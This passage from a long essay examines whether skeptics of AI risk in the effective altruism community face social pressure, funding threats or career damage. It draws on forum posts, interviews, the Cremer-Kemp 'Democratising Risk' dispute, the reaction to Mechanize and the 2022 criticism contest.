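Grilo asked Tremlett for more transparency, recalling that the Forum once had a regular thread for announcing bans. Another user, who had been warned privately about voting, remembered moderators giving such warnings in public. Tremlett had been reluctant to publicise moderation because a private message embarrasses people less, especially over a minor offence. Grilo replied that moderators could give mild guidance in public without embarrassing anyone, and that publicity matters most when a decision is contentious.

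Tremlett agreed that it was unfair to leave Bouchard to explain the limit herself. He promised to ask the other moderators about bringing back public comments, and to say more about her case if they agreed. He also liked the idea of a live log that would show, without naming anyone, when moderators had messaged someone. Then he had to take leave, and a colleague wrote that the rest of the team didn't have the capacity to continue the discussion for him.

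There is no clear sign that regular publication has resumed. The notices in *Moderator Comments* are undated, so some may be newer than the dispute, but those at the top of the page don't mention Bouchard. In early November 2026 Bouchard was still writing long comments, including some under other people's posts. Neither she nor the moderators seem to have announced whether the limit still applies.

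## What skeptics and insiders say about social pressure

Most evidence about social pressure in effective altruism comes from people describing their own experience, because a friend's disappointment, unlike a score or a rate limit, leaves no record. How much weight these accounts deserve depends largely on who gave them and why they spoke up.

### Twenty-two interviews

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) summarises interviews with 22 members of the movement who doubted the importance of AI risk. Trötzmüller recruited them through the movement's subreddit, its Facebook group and two Slack channels, inviting people who thought the risk small and the concerns "overblown". He interviewed only those who said that general AI could not plausibly cause human extinction without a bad actor using it as a tool, or that the movement overrated AI safety. Many of them thought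 extinction was plausible and objected only to the priority the movement gave AI safety.

Ninety per cent of the participants had spent at least ten hours on AI safety, 40% had spent at least 100, and nearly half used machine learning in their jobs. About two-thirds spent five hours a week or less on effective altruism, so most had less to lose than someone whose salary and friends come from the movement. When a commenter asked whether the wording of the invitation had biased the sample, Trötzmüller answered that the sample was biased in many ways and that nobody should treat it as representative.

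Most of the interviews concerned AI itself, but some of the complaints were about the community. One was that AI safety looked like a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky, and another that it was the perfect "mind virus" for people in tech, who learn that what they already do all day is the most important thing in history. One interviewee traced the belief to a few respected thinkers and suspected an echo chamber, because outsiders didn't seem to reach the same conclusion by themselves. Another thought people chose the problem for its status and then used their intelligence to justify the choice. (Trötzmüller didn't count how often each complaint came up, and several could come from one person.)

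These theories are about why other people believe in AI risk, and they reveal little about how those people treat doubters. The closest thing to a report of pressure was a complaint that the movement pushes people towards AI safety when they would do better elsewhere, and that they feel guilty if they can't find a job in it. None of the published statements describes a lost friend or a hostile reception. That is only weak evidence that such things were rare, because Trötzmüller asked people why they disagreed, not how others treated them for disagreeing. He also believed the risk was substantial and wanted to improve how the community explains it, so some interviewees may have been too polite to complain about the community to him.

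Trötzmüller proposed a library of answers to skeptics' arguments, modelled on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts misinformation about climate change. A commenter called Marshall thought this was the wrong model because climate scientists broadly agree that people are warming the planet, while AI experts had reached no such agreement about existential risk. Marshall preferred debates with the strongest skeptics to a campaign to educate them. The choice also matters socially, because people can usually tell whether someone wants to hear their opinion or correct it.

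### "Phew, they didn't notice anything"

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist who helped run the Finnish effective altruism group, published a long post called "How I failed to form views on AI safety" in April 2022. She had read two of the best-known books on the subject and taken an introductory course, but she still couldn't say what she thought. When she raised a concern, she often felt that people wanted to correct it, and almost never that they took it as information. They seemed to be working out whether she was worth persuading, though she added that this impression was probably wrong in most cases.

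During the course, Hyvärinen noticed that she felt relieved after each meeting, as if she had got away with something. She realised she had been attending as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who used the right slang and spoke of safety as something "we" should work on. This kept her from getting at her real intuitions, so the discussions never changed them. Nobody had threatened her, and an organiser watching would have seen her grow more talkative, with no sign of a chilling effect.

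She also had reasons to want to be convinced. The field had funding, people she admired worked in it, and her skills were relevant. She thought she might have to leave the movement if she decided it was wrong about something so large, and she liked her friends there.

Hyvärinen asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she stopped trying to find out whether AI safety was important and assumed by default that it wasn't. They talked for a few hours and said yes. They also wanted her to stay in the group, unless she started actively working against AI safety. She concluded that the expectation troubling her was probably her own. Few people who fear a social penalty check whether it exists. In her case it mostly didn't, although close friends are more accepting than strangers or employers.

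Hyvärinen worried about strangers too, and expected some readers to be angry that she had disliked Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Her post has 213 karma on the EA Forum. The designer of the course she had taken replied that she was probably unconvinced partly because she was applying unusually high standards of rigour. The designer also rewrote a passage of the curriculum after she criticised its use of the word "deceive". Some members of her group knew that she worked in AI, and one told her that her doubts had led them to take the risk less seriously.

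### Drifting away

fergusq, who later asked AI safety advocates to meet the standards of evidence-based policy, wrote a more hostile account in September 2022. It has 51 karma. Friends had founded fergusq's local group and then, in fergusq's words, changed their entire lives to fit the movement, while fergusq stopped going to its events. When fergusq told people that AI didn't pose a significant risk, they often asked for proof, and answered any point about current systems by saying that better ones were only a matter of time. Nobody can prove that a technology won't exist in the future.

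This is one of the clearest first-hand reports of a higher standard of evidence. But fergusq also wanted proof, specifically peer-reviewed research on how likely the danger was, and compared belief in the danger to belief in God. It was the same dispute about the burden of proof, but between friends.

fergusq faced pressure from the other direction at university. Most researchers fergusq had met there were hostile to the idea of AI risk, and one teacher used an early lecture to explain how absurd the fear was. A student who moved between the two groups in 2022 could expect disapproval for either opinion. Hyvärinen had a similar worry, since becoming convinced would have meant deciding that almost everyone who had taught her about AI was wrong.

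fergusq left by choice, and a major reason was the beliefs themselves, which fergusq compared to incoherent science fiction. Yarrow Bouchard described a similar disillusionment in early 2025, months before the dispute with the Forum's moderators. Bouchard had felt at home in the movement from about 2015 to 2017 or 2018, when global poverty came first and AGI was on the margins. The first reason Bouchard gave for no longer caring about the community was that "the AGI thing" had got out of hand. Bouchard also cited LessWrong's influence, impenetrable jargon, and the way members responded to sexual harassment and racism, so AI was only part of the reason.

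Some people will leave a group that mostly talks about something they think is a mistake because belonging to it is unpleasant, even if nobody has mistreated them. Bouchard's and fergusq's reasons are good evidence that the change in the movement's priorities led members to leave, but much weaker evidence that anyone penalised them for objecting. One reader who thought the focus on AI was justified told Bouchard that critics' voices were important and asked Bouchard to stay.

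### What a student organiser rewarded

Some of the better evidence of unequal treatment comes from Dave Banerjee, who admitted to practising it. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he explained why he had resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group and left the community. Three months after he joined, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He knew little about it and had no time to read the counterarguments, but he went home calling himself an AI safety supporter and a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the effects of their actions on future generations).

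One attendee of effective altruism events said that people there rewarded him socially for saying he took AI safety seriously. Once he began to doubt that view, he had to explain himself, while people who still held it didn't. He wished that experienced members would ask newcomers more often why they took AI safety seriously, and guessed that the members didn't because they were excited to have found a recruit.

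Banerjee had done the same. At the end of an introductory course, he asked five participants which problem they considered most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, although neither had a background in AI, and didn't follow up with the other three.

This comes unusually close to a fair comparison, because all five students took the same course with the same organiser and answered the same question. The two who gave the favoured answer got more help. But they may also have seemed keener in other ways, and five students in one group can't show how common this was. None of the five was necessarily a skeptic, since someone who thinks malaria is more urgent may never have considered whether AI is dangerous. Still, the story shows how a group can favour one opinion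 without anyone being unkind to people who hold another, and the other three students may never have known that they missed out on help.

Banerjee thought retreats made this worse because newcomers who don't know anyone find it awkward to disagree with an organiser, and by the time they get home and can read the other side, the conclusion already feels normal. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, recalled workshops that deliberately used the same intensity to make people receptive. Many of the staff were convinced that existential risk was urgent, but the commenter never heard them discuss steering participants towards AI safety. Banerjee's post left the commenter with a much lower opinion of the movement's university recruitment.

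Banerjee warned that he had written more aggressively than he intended, that he knew other universities' groups mainly from talking to their organisers, and that he probably overestimated facilitators' influence. He suspected that most students who stayed had arrived with similar views. If so, much of the agreement he saw came from the kind of selection Trammell described, and the retreats and praise contributed less to it than they seemed to.

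Some people who take up AI safety are questioned too, and skeptics aren't the only ones who feel anxious about having the wrong opinion. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, recalls hearing on entering the field that it was important to form one's own views instead of relying on cleverer people. Nanda found this so stressful that he nearly gave up trying to join. Banerjee would presumably have liked more of this demand at Columbia. Aspiring researchers may have met it more often than students on an introductory course did, or Nanda and Banerjee may just have met different people.

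### MacAskill's explanation

The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied to Banerjee's post that he had also felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of existential risk from AI, and disliked it. His biggest worry about his beliefs was that they might be very different if he had happened to live among different people.

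MacAskill's account of feeling this pressure is stronger evidence than the same complaint from a newcomer. He had plenty of status, was very worried about AI and wanted the movement to spend more on it, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. If he could feel the pressure, a student with no reputation or contacts probably could too. But he didn't report any penalty for resisting it, so his account is evidence only that the pressure exists.

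MacAskill thought the trouble arose because the same people were trying both to find out what is true and to change the world. He wrote that someone who believes the end of the world is near sees a person who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful", since that person may be spreading misinformation. Even a tolerant person who held this belief could become impatient with debate, because it would seem to delay an urgent response.

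Hyvärinen's friends were happy to keep a friend who was no use to the cause, but not one who worked against it, which is roughly what MacAskill's explanation predicts. Quiet doubters may therefore have little to fear while public critics have more, so their differing accounts could both be accurate. The explanation also implies that the pressure should grow as people come to expect AGI sooner and consider it more dangerous.

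MacAskill's second reason was that organisers of local groups want to show that their work succeeds, and new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Banerjee's experience fits this. He once ran a retreat for new members that he thought had gone well socially, but then felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously.

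MacAskill's main suggestion was to give AI safety its own movement, so that effective altruism could return to asking how to do the most good without one answer crowding out the others. One commenter objected that this might further reduce intellectual diversity, because shared conferences and groups at least kept people with different priorities talking. Separation would help members who prefer global health, but it would do little for someone who thinks the AI safety movement is mistaken, since that person would then be arguing with it from outside.

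### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Some people who work on existential risk have doubts of their own. *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a respected professional in the field who accepted the arguments but didn't feel their force. Cotton-Barratt considers existential risk one of the top priorities of our time, but he wanted people in this position to examine their doubts and discuss them openly. He suspected that a social environment that encourages people to take explicit arguments seriously can discourage them from taking anything else seriously. An experienced engineer with a vague sense that a scenario is wrong would then keep quiet because they had no precise objection. Cotton-Barratt thought this effect was especially strong for AI.

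One reader who also worked on existential risk replied with a long list of skeptical thoughts. Another found the movement's enthusiasm for self-criticism tiresome and compared airing doubts to rage therapy, which encourages people to scream and hit things in the mistaken belief that this gets rid of anger.

A third, who worked on animal suffering, posted anonymously for fear of damaging their professional reputation. The commenter thought an unaligned AI might well destroy humanity and wasn't sure this would be bad, given how people treat animals. This is direct evidence of a chilling effect, but not on skepticism about AI. Most employers would be alarmed by the commenter's view, whatever they thought about AI.

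In the same discussion, a commenter perceived a "frosty response" whenever Matthew Barnett, the skeptic who later helped found the company Mechanize, criticised what the commenter called AI doomerism. The skepticism page lists two posts by Barnett from the seven months before that discussion, with 117 and 65 karma, both above the page's median for their year. These scores don't rule out a frosty response, because readers can upvote a post and still be cold to its author in the comments, and coldness is hard to measure.

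### Welcome, and costs on the other side

Some skeptics were explicitly welcomed. When a new user, Zed Tarar, criticised the case for AI risk in November 2023, another user, JWS, replied that such posts should be welcome on the Forum and hoped Tarar would stay. JWS praised some of the arguments and objected in detail to others, including Tarar's habit of attributing people's fears to bias. Tarar called this good feedback. JWS then suggested that Tarar retract or soften some earlier comments blaming the whole movement for the views of a part of it, and Tarar compared this to Republicans answering every criticism by saying it applies only to a vocal few.

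The exchange stayed friendly, but JWS counted as an AI risk skeptic by the movement's standards, and so did titotal, who had also asked Tarar to stay. Their encouragement doesn't show how believers feel. Cotton-Barratt's post and the course designer's reply to Hyvärinen are better evidence of tolerance, because both came from people who thought the risk was serious.

People who are very worried about AI risk also report social pressure. Other members have had mixed reactions to Holly Elmore, the pause campaigner who complained of "snobby discouragement". In an argument about whether she still counted as a prominent effective altruist, one member wrote that she had good intentions but did not speak for them, and that many of her online statements went against the movement's norms. The member had the impression that she had intentionally sacrificed significant influence. Even so, Elmore's posts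 have scored well on the Forum.

Elmore's campaign and the skeptics' doubts are both awkward for members who consider AI extremely dangerous but still work closely with the companies building it. In 2022, a skeptic Trötzmüller interviewed complained of never getting a real answer about why, if the danger was so great, nobody was discussing a total ban on AI development. A pause campaigner could have asked the same question. This overlap fits the idea that the community is hardest on people whose views are far from its mainstream, though tone could also explain Elmore's reception.

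### People who don't write posts

Published accounts can misrepresent how common social pressure is, because members who felt none have little reason to write about it and people who left quietly are no longer around to do so. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 skeptics feel pressured. Of those 200, 120 leave without a word and ten of the remaining 80 publish an account. Four of the other 800 skeptics also publish one. Pressure then appears in 71% of the accounts, although only 20% of skeptics felt it. A survey of current members would underestimate the share, since it would reach at most 80 pressured skeptics among the 880 who remain, or about 9%.

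Few surveys have addressed this question even indirectly. In *What do staff at CEA believe?*, Lizka (2023) reported on an anonymous survey she ran at the Centre for Effective Altruism, mainly to check how comfortable staff were talking about which causes matter most. Of about 40 staff, 31 took part. Their comfort matters because they run the conferences and moderate the Forum, but anyone very uncomfortable with the Centre's priorities had probably not applied to work there. In early 2024 an informal online poll asked members how much pressure they felt not to express views that differed from their manager's or organisation's. The answers ranged from none to extreme. The poll wasn't specifically about AI, and people with a grievance were more likely to fill it in.

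Larger surveys have measured what members think of the movement's priorities. According to Longterm Wiki, Rethink Priorities found that satisfaction with the community fell in the winter of 2023–24, and that complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* explains that the movement's 2024 survey, which about 1,850 people answered, covered which causes members favour and how they would divide the movement's resources. These results don't show whether members feel social pressure, because people can think the movement spends too much on AI and still feel free to say so.

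One finding suggests how pressure could arise without anyone applying it. A survey of about 250 actively involved members found weaker support for longtermism than the participants had predicted. A critic replied that AI risk ranks much higher among the most engaged members, so the participants may have been thinking of the people they hear from most. Either way, a doubter who overestimates how many others are convinced may stay silent even when several people in the room share the doubt.

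No published survey seems to have asked members directly whether they feel able to voice doubts about AI. A useful survey would include former members and ask the same questions of people with other unpopular views, such as pause campaigners. It would also ask separately what respondents feared and what happened when they spoke, because Hyvärinen's answers to those two questions were very different.

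## Reports of threatened funding and damaged careers

The best-known report of funding pressure on critics of effective altruism comes from two researchers who were not AI risk skeptics. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticised how scholars study existential risk in general. Both thought the subject was important but objected to the ideas that dominated it.

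They called these ideas the techno-utopian approach and traced them to transhumanism, which values people becoming something more than human, total utilitarianism, which seeks as much happiness in the universe as possible, and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future often matter most. Cremer and Kemp objected that the field's standard definitions take these unusual beliefs for granted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. His definition covers a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology, as well as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction, to draw on more disciplines, and to give the public a say in policy.

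They leaned towards more caution on AI than many of the people they criticised. They complained that leading texts dismissed the idea of stopping dangerous technologies, and one reader thought they were suggesting that people could decide not to build AGI. Their experience is therefore evidence about how the community treats critics of its leading thinkers. Someone who thinks AI is safe might be treated better or worse.

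### Warnings before publication

Cremer and Kemp posted the paper online on 28 December 2021. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a Forum post about writing it, Cremer called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. The paper had reached version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Cremer and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutes, and whether the people they criticised would be upset.

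Cremer also said that reviewers had set an "unbelievably high" burden of proof. She compared this with the field's treatment of differential technological development, the proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The field had adopted it, she wrote, with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. This is the right kind of comparison for a claim of unequal scrutiny, but the reviews are private, so outsiders can't check how much more the reviewers asked of her. A paper that criticises a whole field also gives reviewers more to object to than a paper with one proposal.

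Cremer said senior scholars had told the authors in private that any critique of the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some tried to stop the paper from being published, largely for that reason. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." By her account, the scholars were predicting what funders would do, and no funder had made a threat.

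She didn't name the scholars or explain what they had done to stop the paper. She said many reviewers in the movement had been exemplary and had improved the argument. Others privately thanked the authors for "standing in the firing line" and asked them not to reveal that they agreed.

### Whether funders would have minded

Several people with influence over grants replied in the comments. Will MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to help find money for similar critiques. One grantmaker wrote that the paper wouldn't count against the authors or their institutes. Another commenter said that whoever had warned them "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds said the organisation was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas.

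A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism argued that the feared punishment was implausible. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and received regular grants from Open Philanthropy, and the commenter couldn't imagine the funder ending those grants over one paper. Kemp's institute didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grants to lose. The commenter had listened to many private conversations among the movement's leaders and had looked hard for a "smoking gun" without finding one. They disclosed that they were about to start a job at Open Philanthropy.

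Cremer largely agreed. She had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their answers unconvincing, and her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. But she was troubled that people lower down, who influenced junior researchers' grants and jobs, had believed in the danger and acted on it.

Such people weren't necessarily foolish. Cremer and Kemp's paper put Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Humanity Institute at more than $14 million. Suppose an institute depends on that much money, and its director sees a 1% chance that a paper will cost the institute all of it. The expected loss is $140,000, which is probably more than the paper is worth to the institute. The director might therefore discourage the paper despite being 99% sure that the funder wouldn't mind. If the funder's public reassurance lowers the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss is still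 $14,000. A junior researcher may learn only that the director is against publishing.

The funders' reassurances could be sincere even if the pressure on Cremer and Kemp was real. Cremer's account is fairly good evidence of a chilling effect, since it describes people who acted on their fear and others who hid their agreement, but it is very weak evidence that funders retaliate.

Some readers later suggested that the hostility was a reaction to Emile Torres, a fierce public opponent of longtermism who had co-authored an early draft. When a commenter asked about this, Cremer answered that the reviewers she had complained about didn't know Torres had been involved. She and Kemp had parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, and because they expected many effective altruists to discount anything with Torres's name on it. If she remembers correctly, Torres's involvement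 can't explain those reviewers' behaviour. But her expectation about the name is slight evidence that readers judge criticism partly by who wrote it.

### Bad arguments and unwelcome ones

A user called Rubi thought the paper was poorly argued and that this explained most of the reaction to it. Rubi complained that the paper covered too much and skipped obvious replies, such as the case for differential technological development and the difficulty of giving future generations a vote. Rubi agreed that a field is in terrible shape if people lose funding for criticising its main ideas. But Rubi wrote that funders may properly stop paying someone who keeps making bad arguments, especially if those arguments would do harm if believed.

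Cremer read this as a hint that she and Kemp deserved to lose their grants. Rubi denied it and said the paper was well within acceptable limits. Cremer also replied that nobody else in the field had to answer every hypothetical objection. Rubi said the request was only to answer the most obvious ones.

Rubi's principle is hard to reject, since no funder can support everyone, and a Christian charity or an animal rights group may reasonably prefer applicants who share its aims. But another user, Guy, pointed out that people find it hard to judge research separately from its conclusions. A funder who finds a skeptic's work weak may be right, or may be holding it to a higher standard because the conclusion is unwelcome, and the skeptic can't tell which from the rejection letter. Several commenters thought that more funders would help. If five independent funders all turn someone down, the work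 is more likely to be weak than if only one does.

Critics with no interest in AI have had the same difficulty. Michael Plant, who founded the Happier Lives Institute, had argued since 2015 that GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, should take mental health and people's own reports of their happiness more seriously. He felt that its staff considered him a crank and hoped he would go away. Other people then assumed that GiveWell had good reasons. He wrote that GiveWell began to engage properly in 2021, after some of its donors asked for its opinion.

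An Open Philanthropy researcher replied that he had looked into happiness research in 2015, found serious flaws in the studies and moved on. He never published a full report, so outsiders could not tell whether he had considered the research and disagreed with it or had neglected it.

### What happened to the authors

Neither Cremer nor Kemp seems to have publicly reported losing a grant or a job because of the paper. Nobody seems to have published their later grant applications, so the public would not know if a funder had quietly refused one. In September 2024 they published the paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which also includes work by other researchers in the field they had criticised.

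Cremer wrote about the aftermath under the username CarlaZoeC. She was encouraged at first, writing that members had "so far been kind towards" her since publication and seemed to care that all arguments got a hearing. She hoped her example would show others that speaking up was "not so bad".

Her later comments were more bitter. She had suggested reforms such as whistleblower protection and wider control over grants, and had met MacAskill to discuss them. He said he was busy and would pass them to his team, but she never heard back. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, she criticised the movement in the press and grew tired of members accusing her of bad faith. By then she no longer considered herself an effective altruist.

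She also reported that FTX had been interested in funding several projects she cared about, including work on how communities reason. She wasn't sure its motives were good, because it may just have wanted to spend money quickly. But the interest doesn't fit the prediction that criticising central figures would make her ideas unfundable. The losses she described were of friends, collaborators and mentors, and most came before anyone outside the field had read the paper.

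### Criticism that nobody publishes

In January 2023 about ten anonymous effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk, and many lived on short grants or savings. They argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" critiques, such as a proposal to rate a charity 12% higher, but resists "deep" ones that question its basic approach or its prominent figures. They had noticed that few deep critiques won funding and that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions. They concluded that people would be wise to drop any project idea that could look like a deep critique.

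They cited Cremer and Kemp as an example and added that the dispute had caused significant conflict inside Kemp's institute for much of 2021. This supports Cremer's account if some of them saw the conflict themselves, but they are anonymous, so readers can't tell. *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse than Commonly Recognized*, a 2022 post, also mentioned the case. Its writer wasn't afraid of any particular response but thought that people in the movement had come to fear one another. The second and third accounts partly repeat the first, so readers who see all three may think there is more evidence than there is. The retelling may also frighten people who have never had trouble with a funder.

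When a critic of *Doing EA Better* asked for examples of suppressed work, its authors answered that there were naturally few, since fear had kept people from publishing it. The critic called it circular to write under a pseudonym and then treat the pseudonym as proof that people need one. He also named authors who had criticised the movement's ideas and prospered, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had attacked its views on economic growth when he was about 20 or younger. These examples don't show how much criticism went unwritten.

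*Doing EA Better* is right that a chilling effect would produce silence, but we would also expect silence if few people had a serious criticism to make. A shortage of examples therefore supports neither side much, and a theory that counts both published complaints and their absence in its favour can't be tested by looking for complaints.

Surveys could do better, although people who fear for their grants may not trust a promise of anonymity. A list experiment, which researchers sometimes use to study embarrassing behaviour, would not require any grantee to admit to holding back criticism. Half of a group of grantees would see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four and a fifth, "I have held back a criticism because I feared losing funding." If the first half averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.1, about 30% have held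 back a criticism for that reason.

The method needs a lot of people. With 100 in each half and a fairly typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero. With 400 in each half, the margin would be about 14 points.

A group writing as ConcernedEAs said it would probably stay anonymous until "costly signals" showed that deep criticism was safe. A funder can easily post a friendly comment, so renewing the grant of a harsh, named critic would be more convincing. But a funder can't send that signal to people whose names it doesn't know. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, from early 2023, was less tolerant of anonymity. Its writer agreed that the movement should remove any good reason people had to hide, but thought some anonymous comments showed "actual cowardice" and admitted to an urge to say so anonymously.

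### Incentives without threats

People may censor themselves even when nobody has warned them. A pseudonymous essay on conflicts of interest, entered in the movement's criticism contest in August 2022, made this argument about Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder, who had promised to give away his fortune. Because the movement's reputation had become tied to his, members had a reason to protect him from outsiders and play down doubts from insiders, and they could do so without noticing. The essay argued that the movement should publicise such conflicts even if nobody could show that they had changed a decision.

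*Doing EA Better* says the author had received no money from the movement but feared for their career. The author also noticed a conflict of interest, since the contest's judges were mostly effective altruists and a harsher essay might do worse. The essay won no prize, although a judge thought it worth highlighting. About ten weeks later FTX collapsed amid fraud, damaging the movement much as the author had warned.

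That warning was impressive, but it doesn't show that self-censorship had happened. The better evidence is that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, had presented Bankman-Fried as someone to admire without describing his donations as a conflict of interest. One reader replied that every source of money creates conflicts, since ten large donors would bring ten milder ones and thousands of small donors would push charities towards whatever looks good in an advertisement.

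The argument can apply to more than one side of the AI debate, as the quarrel over Yudkowsky's salary and Barnett's company showed. Researchers on AI safety grants and donors with shares in AI companies can have opposite interests, so it is impossible to tell from incentives alone which opinions people will withhold.

### The reaction to Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced that they were leaving or had left the AI research group Epoch AI to found the automation company Mechanize. All three doubted the usual case for AI catastrophe, and Epoch had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The announcement angered many effective altruists and AI safety advocates, so the episode might look like a clear case of the community punishing skeptics.

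But most of the objections were to what the company planned to do. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Holly Elmore, the pause campaigner, told Besiroglu that this was "the opposite of keeping the world safe" and called him a traitor. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* reports that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, praised the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most labour would be "a huge loss for most humans". Aguirre's objection would apply even if AI stayed under human control.

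Jeroen W wrote in *Jeroen W's Shortform* on the Forum that he feared Mechanize would speed up AI and raise the odds of an existential catastrophe. He asked the founders to explain why they thought it was safe, proposed a public debate, and urged people not to attack them personally. He also compared Mechanize to Anthropic, whose founders were worried about AI. If he objected to both companies, he wasn't objecting to skepticism about AI risk. The founders seem to have understood the complaint in much the same way, since Barnett and colleagues began their later reply by writing that critics say their work "will destroy the world".

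A second group of critics felt betrayed. Some thought the founders had used a safety-minded charity's money and knowledge to prepare a business. One LessWrong user wrote that Open Philanthropy had basically funded Mechanize. When another user asked for a source, the first replied that Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, and conceded that it was too strong to say the founders had built the company while working at Epoch. Others doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organisation, and pointed out that Barnett had been open about his opinions for years.

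Those years are evidence against the idea that skepticism alone damages people's careers. The founders had held research jobs funded by the movement while publicly disagreeing with many of its members about AI. The anger came when they started building. One commenter argued that the community should stay open to doubts about the size of the risk but condemn people who act on overconfident doubts in ways that seem harmful. A skeptic may find this less tolerant than it sounds, because people normally act on their beliefs and the community decides which actions seem harmful.

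Jaime Sevilla's treatment comes closer to a penalty for opinions. Sevilla remained director of Epoch, but wrote that he had become more skeptical of AI risk, supported faster AI development on balance, and "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit from it. One user accused him of selfishness in the mistaken belief that he had joined Mechanize, which the user later corrected. Others said they were disappointed in his values, because effective altruists are supposed to care about strangers too.

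TFD, who takes AI risk seriously, thought the real disagreement was over AI and the talk of family was a distraction. Many people who want to slow AI down also want to protect their children, and nobody calls them selfish. That comparison is good but imperfect. Sevilla had also said he wouldn't accept a century's delay even if it cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, since everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. Someone who cares equally about future people could object to this without thinking AI is especially dangerous.

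One commenter asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised them, while accepting that donors may have got the forecasts they paid for. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours should then also refund its donors, since it had shifted its focus to AI. This is a good test of the rule, because a duty to refund donors would penalise skepticism if it applied only to organisations that became less worried about AI.

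The most direct threat to skeptics' careers came from a user who wrote that organisations that forecast or test AI needed to be more careful about whom they employed, since people who leave a job keep the knowledge and influence it gave them. The user didn't want to exclude everyone with long timelines, and said that an honest and responsible person might deserve a job despite holding opposite views. They also suggested that Epoch might now find it harder to raise money, which would affect colleagues who had nothing to do with Mechanize.

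A critic of the proposal asked how an organisation could forecast AI well if it hired only people who already agreed about when AGI would come. The proposer suggested keeping a range of opinions while setting firm rules, possibly in contracts, against leaving to start a company that speeds up AI. The critic doubted that anyone independent-minded would sign such a contract. The rule would apply to believers and skeptics alike, but it would restrict skeptics more, because they are more likely to see nothing wrong with founding such a company. An employer that wanted to avoid this risk could prefer applicants who were already worried about AI, and the skeptics it turned down might never learn why.

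## Grants, posts and prizes that went to skeptics

Funders in effective altruism have repeatedly paid people to argue that AI is less dangerous, or further away, than the funders believed. These payments are the most concrete evidence against the claim that skepticism costs people money, because the sums are public, although outsiders can't see what the same funders refused to pay for.

### The 2022 criticism contest

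In 2022 the EA Forum's staff organised a contest for criticism of the movement's ideas, organisations and habits. *Announcing a contest* promised about $100,000 in prizes. People submitted 341 entries, and the judges gave 31 of them a total of $120,000. Three authors won $20,000 or more, seven entries won $5,000 each and twenty won $1,000 each.

Few of the winners wrote about AI, and only two gave AI risk skeptics much support. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which compares the computing AI needs with the computing done by brains and by evolution to estimate when AI might match people. Lin doubted that the AI designs of 2022 would scale up to AGI, and that the comparison with evolution gave a safe upper limit on the computing needed. David Thorstad won $1,000 for a paper in which he argued that people who think existential risk is very high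 should see less value in reducing it, unless they also expect the danger to fall sharply soon. The judges gave another $1,000 to a Forum user who had posted a rebuttal in the comments.

Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for warning people worried about AI not to talk themselves into an arms race, which is not really a skeptic's argument. James Fodor's critique of AI takeover stories won no prize, although one judge named it as a personal favourite.

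Some people complained that the judges had rewarded the less threatening critics. One reader counted only four winners whose essays might make a committed member think less of effective altruism as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz entered a criticism of the contest itself, listing 21 assumptions he thought were built into it. He won $1,000, though many judges disagreed with him.

The judges had tried to avoid favouring safe entries by letting an essay win if a few of them strongly supported it. One suspected that essays attacking the movement's foundations seldom made practical recommendations because doing either takes so much work. Another agreed that important kinds of criticism were missing, and quoted a suggestion to add a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism.

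The reader's count of four leaves out Lin's review, which questioned a standard reference on how soon AI might arrive. Such a critique can threaten a movement's spending priorities without making anyone want to leave it.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

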